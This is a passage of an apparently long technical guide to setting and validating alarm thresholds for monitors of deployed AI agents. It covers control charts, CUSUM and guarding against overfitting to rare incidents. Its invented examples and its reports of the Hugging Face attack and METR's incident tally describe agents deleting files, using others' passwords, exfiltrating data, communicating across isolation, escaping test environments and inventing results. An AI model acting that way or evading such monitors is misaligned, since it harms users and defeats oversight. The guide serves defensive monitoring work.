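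The accuracy gain is also uncertain. The error bars overlapped in most settings, and Kramár and colleagues plotted the results by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is. To estimate the cascade's error bars, they treated its error as an average of the two models' errors, weighted by how many requests each handled. With 8% going to Flash, that average is 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The average leaves out the benefit of sending Flash the requests on which the probe is least reliable. The results support the claim that a cascade can come close to a language model's accuracy at low cost more strongly than the claim that it is more accurate.

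### Give each response its own limit

An operator can also use several thresholds to choose between responses. Bista and colleagues propose four for their email filter, based on the conformal p-value, which is low when few legitimate emails score as high as the one being checked.

| Response | Conformal p-value | Limit on legitimate emails that get this response or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Clear automatically | above 10% | none |
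| Send to an analyst | above 1%, up to 10% | 10% |
| Escalate to a specialist | above 0.5%, up to 1% | 1% |
| Block, with the option to undo it | 0.5% or lower | 0.5% |

The limits are cumulative, so a blocked email also counts towards the 1% and 10%. Like other conformal limits, they hold only on average, and they don't guarantee that a response is worthwhile. Bista and colleagues describe a team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At the rates they measured for BERT, the analyst tier would flag about 4,500 more legitimate emails a day and catch only two or three more phishing emails.

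Coarse scores can leave a tier empty. GPT-4o had the same threshold at limits of 0.5% and 1%, so no emails would go to the specialists, and a small rise in score could move an email straight from analyst review to being blocked.

The invented company could assign its responses as follows.

| Response (invented data) | Score | Cumulative false-alarm limit | Harmless sessions a week | Failures a week |
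|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Below the low threshold | none | 97,990 | 1 |
| Review by a second model | Low to middle | 2% | 1,900 | 2 |
| Escalate to a person | Middle to high | 0.1% | 90 | 3 |
| Block | Above the high threshold | 0.01% | 10 | 4 |

These limits are the company's targets, and its log is too small to certify the strictest one. The company can compare costs to decide whether a stronger response is justified. Suppose blocking a failure prevents $20,000 of damage that would happen before a person could respond, while a wrong block costs $1,000 in lost work. Blocking is then worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 4.8%. Above the high threshold, 28.6% of sessions are failures, so the company should block them. Between the middle and high thresholds, only 3.2% are failures, so it should leave those sessions to a person.

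Some actions need a strict response whatever their score. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to an outside service. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

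## Set alarms on failure rates that change over time

An alarm on a rate, unlike one on single sessions, has to detect changes such as an agent's failure rate rising from 2% to 3% after an update. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats this as the kind of problem that factories solve with statistical process control. The operator calculates one number per period, such as the share of sessions that fail or the share of requests the model refuses. An alarm sounds when that number leaves the range it had while the system worked well.

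A second hypothetical company labels 1,000 randomly chosen agent sessions every day. Normally 2% are failures, or about 20 a day.

### Set a control limit above the normal rate

The daily rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If *p* is the normal rate and *n* the number of labelled sessions, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.44 percentage points here. A control limit lies a chosen number of standard deviations, *z*, above the normal rate:

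limit = *p* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *z* = 3, the limit is 3.3%, so the alarm sounds at 34 or more failures. With *z* = 2, the limit is 2.9%, and the alarm sounds at 29 or more. The table shows how often each alarm would sound, first from the usual bell-curve approximation and then from exact binomial probabilities.

| Limit (invented data) | Rate has risen to 3%: alarm, approximate | Exact | Rate is still 2%: false alarm, approximate | Exact |
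|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 27.1% of days | 25.3% | 0.13% of days | 0.24% |
| Two standard deviations | 58.4% of days | 59.9% | 2.3% of days | 3.3% |

The bell-curve approximation is good enough for estimating the chance of catching the rise, but it underestimates how often false alarms occur. Counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm about every 411 days instead of the predicted 741.

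Both calculations assume that sessions fail independently. But one broken tool can cause dozens of failures in a day, so real counts vary more than the binomial formula predicts. If the variance were twice as large, the three-deviation limit would give a false alarm about every two months. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes models for disease counts that allow for this extra variation. A simpler check is to compare the spread of past daily rates with the 0.44 points that the formula gives.

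### Check what went into the baseline

The normal rate, or baseline, comes from past data, which includes bad periods. Suppose the second company averages its last four weeks, and a fault pushed the failure rate to 4% in one of them. The baseline becomes 2.5% and the three-deviation limit rises to almost 4%. If the failure rate then rose to 3%, the alarm would go off on about 4% of days instead of 25%.

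Regular cycles cause both false alarms and missed problems. If 1.5% of sessions fail on weekdays and 3.25% at weekends, the average is still 2%. The three-deviation limit would give a false alarm on about four weekend days in ten, but it would catch a weekday rise from 1.5% to 2.5% only about 5% of the time. The company needs separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

Public health agencies have dealt with these problems for decades. The UK Health Security Agency's standard method for detecting outbreaks fits a trend and a seasonal effect to five years of weekly counts. It gives less weight to weeks far above the fitted curve, so that past outbreaks distort the baseline less. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe how the agency changed the method for Covid-19, when older data were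 of little use. The new version used a 42-day baseline with an effect for each day of the week. The baseline ended 15 days before the current date, so a new outbreak couldn't immediately raise the threshold for detecting it.

A rate can also move because its denominator changes. In March 2021, English schoolchildren began regular testing, and the share of positive tests fell. When test numbers dropped again, that share rose, and more areas got a red warning. Simms and colleagues stopped adjusting for the number of tests and used case counts alone. The second company would get a similar false alarm if it finished a large batch of easy tasks. Switching to raw counts wouldn't help, because the company labels 1,000 sessions every day. It should instead calculate a separate failure rate for each type of task.

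A new version may have a different normal failure rate. A moving baseline, which always covers the most recent periods, would adjust to the new rate, but *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shows that such a baseline can detect a lasting shift only for a limited time. Once the new, worse data fill the whole baseline, alarms become as rare as before. A slow rise in failures might never trigger an alarm. The company should therefore keep a fixed baseline from a version it was satisfied with, and replace it only after someone has reviewed and accepted the new rate.

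### Measure the wait for an alarm

When an alarm is checked every day, precision and recall should be calculated with a time limit for detecting a change. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the second company's alarm goes off on only a quarter of days after a rise to 3%, but it has an 87% chance of going off at least once within a week. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long conversations, counts an alarm as a detection if it comes within 33 turns of a change and as a false alarm if it comes before the change. It sets its thresholds using only conversations without a change.

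Two averages describe such an alarm more directly: the time between false alarms, which is the average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the average wait after a change. For a fixed daily limit, each is 1 divided by the daily chance of an alarm in that situation. With the limit at two standard deviations, the delay is 1.7 days, but false alarms come every 30 days, or 12 times a year. If the system got worse four times a year and the company caught each case, precision would be 25%. At three standard deviations, precision would be 82% and the delay would be 4 days.

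An operator can calculate these figures in advance but may struggle to check them afterwards. Simms and colleagues couldn't measure how many real increases their system caught, because nobody knew exactly when and where they had happened.

### Add up small excesses with CUSUM

A daily limit ignores yesterday. Three days in a row with 32 failures would be strong evidence of a rise, but none of them reaches 34. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward:

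*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is the number of failures on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the sum subtracts every day. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit, *h*. Because *k* is above the normal count, ordinary days pull the sum back towards zero.

A lecture in the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends placing *k* halfway between the normal level and the level to detect. To detect a rise from 20 failures a day to 30, *k* would be 25. Suppose *h* is 10 and the company has 28, 31, 24 and 33 failures on four successive days. The sum is 3, 9, 8 and then 16, so it passes *h* and sets off the alarm on the fourth day, although no single day's count passed the three-deviation limit.

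| Alarm (invented data) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 30 days | 1.7 days |
| Three standard deviations | 411 days | 4.0 days |
| CUSUM with *k* = 25 and *h* = 10 | about 540 days | about 2.9 days |

CUSUM beats the three-deviation limit on both measures, and its advantage grows for smaller changes. After a rise to 2.5%, the three-deviation limit takes about 21 days on average to sound an alarm, while this CUSUM takes roughly 11. After a sudden jump to 10%, either would sound on the first day.

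Small changes still take much longer to detect than large ones. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a company that hosts language models starts giving less accurate answers. The detection delay is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios (how much better each result fits the worse accuracy than the normal one) and raises an alarm when the total reaches log(1/0.01). Any CUSUM that runs long enough will give a false alarm, so the 0.01 is not the probability of ever getting one. The general theory guarantees only an average of at least 100 observations between false alarms, though the real interval is usually much longer.

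The company can also start the sum above zero after a release, when a fault is more likely. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier showing that such a head start has little effect on false alarms.

### Combine a short and a long window

Website operators have a related problem, since they want to hear about an outage within minutes but also about errors that accumulate slowly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is the error budget, and the burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed error rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

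Google recommends calling an engineer when the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. An hour at that rate uses 2% of the month's budget. The long window keeps blips from triggering the alert, and the short one makes it stop about five minutes after the problem ends instead of an hour later. A burn rate above 1 over both the last three days and the last six hours opens a ticket that can wait until the next working day.

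Google advises against requiring the error rate to stay high for a set time before an alert fires, though this looks like a simpler solution. A service that failed completely for 5 minutes in every 10 would never trigger an alert that required 10 bad minutes in a row.

The second company could combine a weekly alarm with a daily check. Over a week's 7,000 sessions, the three-deviation limit falls to 2.5%. Used alone, the weekly alarm would keep sounding for about four days after the company fixed a 3% failure rate, because the window would still contain bad days. To stop it sooner, the company could also require more than 25 failures on the latest day. A day exceeds that count 80% of the time at a 3% failure rate but only 11% of the time at 2%, so the alarm would usually stop on the first normal day.

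Google's numbers don't work for every AI system. If the objective allows 10% of tasks to fail, even a total outage has a burn rate of 10, so an alert set at 14.4 can never go off.

### Watch many rates without too many false alarms

An overall failure rate can hide a serious fault that affects a small part of the traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users complained, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. A change on 29 August spread the problem to 16% of requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. If a bug affected 0.8% of the second company's sessions and made all of them fail, the company's overall failure rate would rise only to 2.8%. The three-deviation limit would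 catch that rise on about 14% of days. Anthropic's bug was probably harder to detect, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Several small faults can also overlap. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April 2026 affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic has since promised more gradual rollouts, which let engineers compare users who have a change with users who don't.

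Separate rates for each server, model version and task type would make such faults easier to find, but every extra rate adds false alarms. Suppose the second company watches 50 independent rates, each from its own 1,000 labelled sessions a day. At least one rate gives a false alarm on 11% of days with three-deviation limits, and on 81% of days with two-deviation limits. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of rates. Each limit has to rise to 40 failures to bring the daily chance of any false alarm among the 50 back to 0.24%, and the alarm for a given rate then catches a rise to 3% on only about 4% of days.

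Correcting for the number of rates doesn't help if each one is too noisy for its limit. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the data never changed. The population stability index, a common measure of how differently new and old data fall into bins, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. This is about what its formula predicts, since with 10 bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each feature, close to the alarm limit of 0.2. For other detectors, the detailed results list the same numbers with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that it greatly reduced their false alarms.

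Checking one rate more often increases the chance of a false alarm, just as watching more rates does. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the common practice of repeating a statistical test with a 5% error rate each time a new result arrives. This gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new result that the system has got worse. The alarm is raised if the gambler reaches 20 units. If the system hasn't got worse, the gambler can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the results are checked. With many rates, the 20-unit threshold is multiplied by the number of rates.

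Li also found that splitting the data can be worthwhile despite this drawback. When quality fell on only one topic, an alarm with a separate score for each topic sounded, but an alarm on the pooled score never did.

### Allow for late labels and changing judges

Recent failure rates look too low if people discover some failures late. Suppose the second company finds 60% of failures on the first day and nearly all of them within four days. A true rate of 3% then looks like 1.8% at first, which is below the normal 2%. Waiting four days before testing each day's rate would delay detection by four days. The company can instead compare first-day rates with past first-day rates, which normally average 1.2%. This test would catch the rise on about 14% of days, so the company could use it as an early warning and repeat the test once the labels are complete. Simms and colleagues left the two most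 recent days off their graphs and marked recent counts as uncertain.

Models can supply some of the missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with model-generated ones. In a question-answering test, the true error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with both kinds of label, compared with 530 with human labels alone, so most of the delay remained.

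If a language model does the labelling, an update to that model can look like a change in the system it judges. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores points to the judge. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs where the judge moved to a newer model version, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt changed the scores. If the alarms for the fixed set and the monitored system sound close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a real decline that happened at the same time.

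### Use longer periods when failures are rare

A daily failure rate means little when most days have no failures. At the first invented company, about one session in 10,000 is a failure. If it labelled 1,000 random sessions a day, it would find no failures on 90% of days, and a single failure would put the day's rate at ten times normal. In a similar example from Google, a service gets 10 requests an hour, so one failed request makes the hourly error rate 10% and uses 13.9% of a month's error budget.

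That company does better by counting the failures that reviewers confirm among its alarms. The raw number of alarms would also change with harmless traffic. At the middle threshold, reviewers confirm an average of 7 failures a week, so a three-deviation limit is 15. If the failure rate stayed the same, the count would reach that limit about once every three years. If failures doubled, it would reach the limit in 43% of weeks, and the company would catch the change after an average of 2.3 weeks. If failures rose by half, it would reach the limit in only about 11% of weeks.

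Sometimes there is too little data to set any alarm limit. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a version of the British method that turns off the alarm when counts are very sparse. If a failure happens only a few times a year, the company should investigate every case without waiting for a trend.

Google suggests getting more data by pooling related services or sending artificial requests. An AI company could run the same set of test tasks every day and track how many fail. But a small service can fail completely without moving the pooled rate much, and a fault that affects only real users' tasks won't appear in the tests.

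## Avoid fitting the threshold to past incidents

When failures are rare, a threshold chosen to catch the few in the log can easily miss the next one. This is overfitting, which means tailoring a rule so closely to a set of cases that it also fits their chance features, such as one failure's unusually high score. The first invented company has 20,000 harmless sessions in its log but only 40 failures, so chance affects its measured recall far more than its measured false-positive rate.

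A common cause is choosing a threshold and measuring its recall on the same cases. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error for a depression questionnaire in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 earlier studies, with 44,503 people, and treated them as a complete population. The best cut-off in that population was a score of 8, where "best" meant the highest sum of recall and the share of people without depression whom the test cleared. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, found the best cut-off for each sample, and compared the sample's recall at that cut-off with the population's recall at 8.

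| People in each sample | People with depression, on average | Average overstatement of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points |

The cut-offs chosen from samples of 100 people ranged from 2 to 21, and even with 1,000 people, only a third of the samples led to a cut-off of 8. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, average recall was within a percentage point of the true figure at every sample size. The false-positive rate was barely affected either way, because each sample had about nine people without depression for every one with it. With 40 failures, the invented company falls between the second and third rows, so it might overstate its recall by two to five percentage points if it fitted its threshold to those failures. The actual amount would depend on its rule for choosing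 the threshold and on how its scores are spread.

### A threshold just below the lowest-scoring failure

A manager who never wants to miss a known failure again might set the threshold just below the lowest score among the 40. This rule gives 100% recall on the log for any monitor, so the company would learn nothing about its own monitor from that result.

The company can still work out a lower limit for recall on new failures, with the same reasoning that gave an upper limit on false alarms. If the failures are independent, the chance that all *n* logged ones score above a level that only a share *R* of such failures exceed is *R*ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives

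*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 40 independent failures, *R* is 92.8%, so we can be 95% confident that a new failure of the same kind has at least that chance of raising an alarm.

That guarantee is useful but may be expensive. Four of the logged failures score below even the low threshold, which already raises 2,000 false alarms a week. Suppose 10% of harmless sessions score above the lowest of the four. A threshold set at that score would raise about 10,000 false alarms a week, which would take 2,500 hours to review. Compared with the low threshold, it would catch about one more failure a week, worth $50,000, but add $400,000 in review costs.

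The guarantee also covers only failures that resemble past ones. A new kind of failure might score the same as ordinary work, and no number of past failures of other kinds can rule that out, so there is no lower bound on recall for new kinds.

### Count incidents as well as sessions

Suppose the incident numbers in the company's record show that its 40 failed sessions came from only 6 incidents. The table lists the incidents by date.

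| Incident (invented data) | Failed sessions | Caught at the low threshold | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleting files outside the project | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 2. Using another person's password | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Deleting files outside the project | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Sending data to an outside address | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Using another person's password | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
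| 6. Sending data to an outside address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty sessions in which agents followed the same faulty instruction are not 20 separate tests of the monitor. If the company treats the record as six independent draws, the guarantee for the threshold set below the lowest score falls from 92.8% to 60.7%. The lower figure also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the first six.

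A much larger event shows how misleading a count of rows can be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to a single coordinating agent.

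A log of that attack could contain 700 failed runs. If the runs were treated as independent, a threshold just below their lowest score would have a guaranteed recall of 99.6%. If they were treated as one incident, the guaranteed recall would be only 5%. The runs would give a fairly precise estimate of how well a monitor catches that attack, but almost no evidence of how well it would catch the next one.

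Pooling incidents across companies has limited value. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Forty-four independent incidents of one kind would guarantee a detection rate of 93.4%. But these ranged from escapes from test environments to invented results, so there were fewer of each kind, and the guarantee for each would be lower.

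Sessions from the same incident usually differ somewhat, so the real amount of evidence lies between the two counts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximation for averages such as recall:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of sessions, *m* is the average number per incident, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same incident. With 40 sessions, 6 incidents and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is about 9. Nobody knows ρ precisely for a record this small, and Baygin and colleagues warn that the formula is less informative when groups differ in size. The invented incidents differ a lot. Half of the sessions come from incident 1, so the middle threshold's 70% recall mostly reflects how well it caught that one incident. The average of the six incidents' separate recalls is only 44%.

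The choice of unit also changes the confidence interval. The exact interval for 28 catches in 40 runs from the recall that would produce 28 or more catches 2.5% of the time to the recall that would produce 28 or fewer 2.5% of the time.

| Threshold (invented data) | Failed sessions caught | 95% interval, if sessions are independent | Incidents with at least one alarm | 95% interval, if incidents are independent |
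|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 of 40 | 76.3% to 97.2% | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| Middle | 28 of 40 | 53.5% to 83.4% | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| High | 16 of 40 | 24.9% to 56.7% | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |

The right-hand columns measure something slightly different, because one alarm may be enough to alert the company to an incident but can't block the other failed sessions. With only six incidents, the intervals are too wide to show even whether the low threshold detects more incidents than the high one misses.

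### Trying many monitors or prompts

A company can overfit through its choice of prompt, even without adjusting the threshold. Suppose it writes 20 prompts for its monitor, sets each one's threshold at the same false-positive rate, and keeps the prompt that catches the most of the 40 failures. If every prompt had a true recall of 70% and they made independent errors, the chosen prompt would catch about 33 failures on average, an apparent recall of 83%. Real prompts tend to miss the same sessions, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but the monitor would still look better than it is.

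Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of selection in Google DeepMind's work on Gemini. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points (seeds) and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the error on separate test data by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, but by only 0.3 points for the median design. Changing the design reduced error more. The best design's median seed had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a simple linear probe. They describe that gap as over 13 times the gain from choosing a seed, which is true of the median gain, but it is about five times the average gain.

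The seed that scored best on the test data was often much better than the one the researchers had chosen. Picking it would have improved their published results without showing that the probe would do better on new traffic. They had deliberately made the validation and test data different, so a seed could score best on one and not on the other.

Kramár and colleagues compared two designs by repeatedly resampling the seeds and redoing the whole selection. Their chosen probe beat one found by an automated search in only 51% of these comparisons, so neither was clearly better. This method is fairer than comparing one lucky seed with another, because it accounts for the luck in both.

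Trying thresholds on the test data can overstate performance even when only one parameter varies. The depression samples varied only one number, and those with about ten cases overstated recall by 6.4 points. The researchers who tried their two-stage monitor's thresholds this way argue that it wasn't a problem because they varied only one parameter. That argument is much stronger for a test set with thousands of attacks than for one with dozens.

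Choosing a monitor is least reliable when none of the candidates works well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes for different kinds of deception by repeatedly splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and checking it on the other. The same probe ranked first on both halves in all 10 splits of a dataset where the probes did well, but the rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20 on a dataset where they did poorly.

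### Lowering the threshold after every miss

If the company responds to every missed failure by lowering the threshold until the alarm would have caught it, the threshold will always end up just below the lowest-scoring failure found so far. This gradually reproduces the manager's rule described earlier. Recall on the logged failures will then always be 100%, even shortly before the alarm misses another one.

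This rule never raises the threshold, so it doesn't limit false alarms. After 40 independent failures of one kind, the next has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring below all of them and lowering the threshold again. These drops become rarer, but each can add many false alarms because harmless sessions are more common at lower scores.

The company should instead add the missed failure to its record and apply the same rule. Suppose the new failure scored between the low and middle thresholds. That range would then contain 9 of 41 logged failures instead of 8 of 40. At 10 failures a week, the low threshold would be expected to catch 2.2 more failures a week than the middle one, up from 2. Its advantage would rise from about $5,000 to about $15,000 a week, but that increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. One miss is therefore weak evidence about the threshold, though it may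 reveal a serious gap in the monitor.

### Group the record by incident, then split it by time

The first safeguard is to keep every session from an incident on the same side of any split. If the company randomly split its failed sessions evenly between the calibration and test sets, about 10 sessions from incident 1 would land in each. The test would then mostly measure whether the alarm detects incidents that were also in the calibration set. For the same reason, retries, copied transcripts and artificial variations of a session should stay in the same set as the original.

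The company should next split the record by time, using older incidents to make its choices and newer ones to test them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls ignoring the order of events "temporal snooping" and notes that several researchers have found it in malware detectors. The middle threshold catches 27 of 36 failed sessions (75%) in the first four invented incidents, but 1 of 4 in the last two. Two incidents are too few to prove that recall has fallen, but a random split could have hidden the difference.

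Whether an incident counts as old depends on when the company learned of it, not when it happened. If a customer reported a March failure in June, the company couldn't have used it to set a threshold in April. An incident that engineers read about before rewriting the monitor's prompt also counts as old, whatever its date, because they may have written the prompt with that incident in mind.

### Leave out one type of incident at a time

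Even if the company splits its data by incident, the test incidents can be of the same types as those used to build the alarm. To estimate how well the alarm would detect an unfamiliar type of failure, the company can leave one type out when building the alarm and then test the alarm on that type.

Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, tested detectors for malicious prompts this way in *When Benchmarks Lie*, leaving out whole datasets. A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

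Part of the explanation is that 6 of the 17 datasets left out in turn contained only malicious prompts and 5 contained only harmless ones. A detector could therefore do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, and a separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A company could create the same shortcut by collecting its failures from incident reports and its harmless sessions from ordinary logs.

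The threshold has to come from the remaining data too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on 29 datasets, leaving out one at a time, and kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout. Adjusting it for each left-out dataset would have tested the adjustment as well as the probe. A fixed 0.5 is stricter than the invented company needs, because the company can calibrate the threshold on its own harmless sessions without having seen the new type of failure.

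Suppose the company uses the highest of its three thresholds that has at least 70% recall on the log. With all 40 failures included, that is the middle threshold. The table shows which threshold the company would choose when leaving out one type of failure at a time.

| Type left out (invented data) | Threshold chosen from the other types | Recall on the other types | Failures of the missing type caught |
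|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | Low | 10 of 14 (71%) | 26 of 26 |
| Using another person's password | Middle | 23 of 30 (77%) | 5 of 10 |
| Sending data outside | Middle | 28 of 36 (78%) | 0 of 4 |

The last column adds up to 31 of 40, or 78%. This is better than the original 70%, and the complete failure in the bottom row doesn't show in the total, so the company should report the types separately. If it trained the monitor on these failures or used them as examples in the prompt, it would also have to remove the missing type from the training data or prompt before each test.

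### Nest every choice inside cross-validation

When the company compares 20 prompts, cross-validation can help it choose one, but the winner's score is still inflated because the company picked it for being high. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) credits Varma and Simon with showing in 2006 that an unbiased estimate requires nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire choice inside each round. For the invented company, the procedure would be:

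1. Set aside one incident.
2. Use the other five to choose a prompt and a threshold, leaving out each of the five in turn to compare the prompts.
3. Apply the chosen prompt and threshold to the incident set aside in step 1, and record the result.
4. Repeat for all six incidents and combine the six results.

The combined result estimates how well the company's *procedure* for building an alarm works on a new incident. The company then runs the procedure once more on all six incidents to get the alarm it will use. If it selected several different prompts across the six rounds, the choice is unstable, and the company has little reason to prefer the prompt from the final run.

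Baygin and colleagues show the effect of making one choice outside the cross-validation loop. Their constructed example has 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 random labels, so no model could really do better than 50%. Choosing the most promising features from all the data before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating that choice inside each round gave 51.7%. Their rule also covers probability calibration and thresholds, which an analyst may apply to the outer test data but never fit there.

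Sessions still need to be grouped when cross-validation is nested. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out that nested cross-validation remains too optimistic if its outer loop splits up related cases. This bias comes from the outer loop because the inner loop only makes the choices.

Nested cross-validation can require a lot of computation when each round trains new models. With 20 candidates, six outer rounds and five inner rounds in each, it takes 606 training runs. A prompted monitor needs no training, so the company can score every session once with each prompt and reuse the scores. But if its engineers had read all six incidents before writing the prompts, no split of the data would leave an unseen incident to test on, and only later incidents would give a clean test.

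### Use the test set once

The last safeguard is a held-out test set that the company doesn't use to make any choices. Baygin and colleagues call the gradual loss of this protection "test-set erosion". If the company rewrites the prompt after a disappointing recall and tests again on the same cases, those cases become development data, even though the monitor never trained on them.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how many cases this takes. To measure *T* models that the company fixed in advance, each to within ε of its true rate with confidence 1 − δ, the test set needs

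ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²) cases.

Measuring one alarm's recall to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 independent failures, and measuring 20 alarms takes 335. The formula no longer works if each alarm depends on the previous one's result. A simple remedy is to use a fresh test set for every round, which would take about 6,700 failures for 20 rounds. These formulas may overstate the number needed because they work for any true recall, but the company has only 40 failures, from 6 incidents.

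In the worst case, repeated use can quickly make a test set unreliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a fairly natural sequence of *k* choices, similar to combining several models, that makes the error measured on *n* cases wrong by on the order of √(*k*/*n*), so the test set no longer provides a useful guarantee once *k* reaches *n*.

Experience with large public benchmarks is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers found little or no overfitting from repeated use. The paper's explanation is that many of the models make similar predictions, so trying another one reveals less about the test set than trying an unrelated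 one would. Similar prompts might protect the invented company in the same way. But those image collections have at least 10,000 test images each, and a set of 40 failures shouldn't be expected to stay reliable under the same repeated use.

Some methods make it safer to reuse test data a limited number of times by revealing less each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm for checking many successive hypotheses against one held-out set without overfitting to it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that such methods give only a noisy estimate of the result, and proposes revealing even less by reporting only whether a hypothesis passed. The company could have someone outside the monitoring team hold the test incidents and report only whether an alarm met a recall target agreed in advance. Even a fail gives the team some information,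 so they should count how many times they ask.

### If past incidents are the only evidence

A manager might reasonably object that these safeguards waste scarce evidence. Past incidents are the company's only real evidence about failures, and keeping two of six for testing leaves only four to learn from.

A partial solution is to set the threshold without using failures. The company can set a limit on false alarms, choose the threshold from harmless sessions alone, and save all six incidents for measuring recall. The middle threshold was set this way, from the 0.1% limit. Its 70% recall therefore lacks the upward bias that comes from picking a threshold for its recall, as does the result for the depression cut-off that Levis and colleagues fixed in advance. The threshold can still be wrong if harmless traffic changes.

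This works only if the incidents didn't influence other choices. If the company compares recall on them at limits of 0.1% and 2% before choosing one, or used them to pick its monitor, it has fitted the alarm to the incidents. It could instead base the limit on its reviewers' time and choose the monitor using red-team failures. Red-team failures have their own problems, but using them keeps the real incidents from influencing the choice.

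However, ignoring past failures when setting the threshold could leave it just above the scores of a group of serious failures that a few more reviews would catch. If the company can put a monetary value on a failure, it may prefer to use the incidents to choose the threshold and accept a less certain estimate of recall. It could then estimate recall from the same six incidents with nested cross-validation and check the result on later incidents.

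Fitting closely to an old incident does make sense when the same failure could happen again in the same form. If an agent has sent data to a particular outside address, a separate rule can raise an alarm whenever any agent contacts that address. This rule would catch an exact repeat without lowering the threshold for the other 100,000 sessions a week.

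## Test the threshold on new traffic and revise it in use

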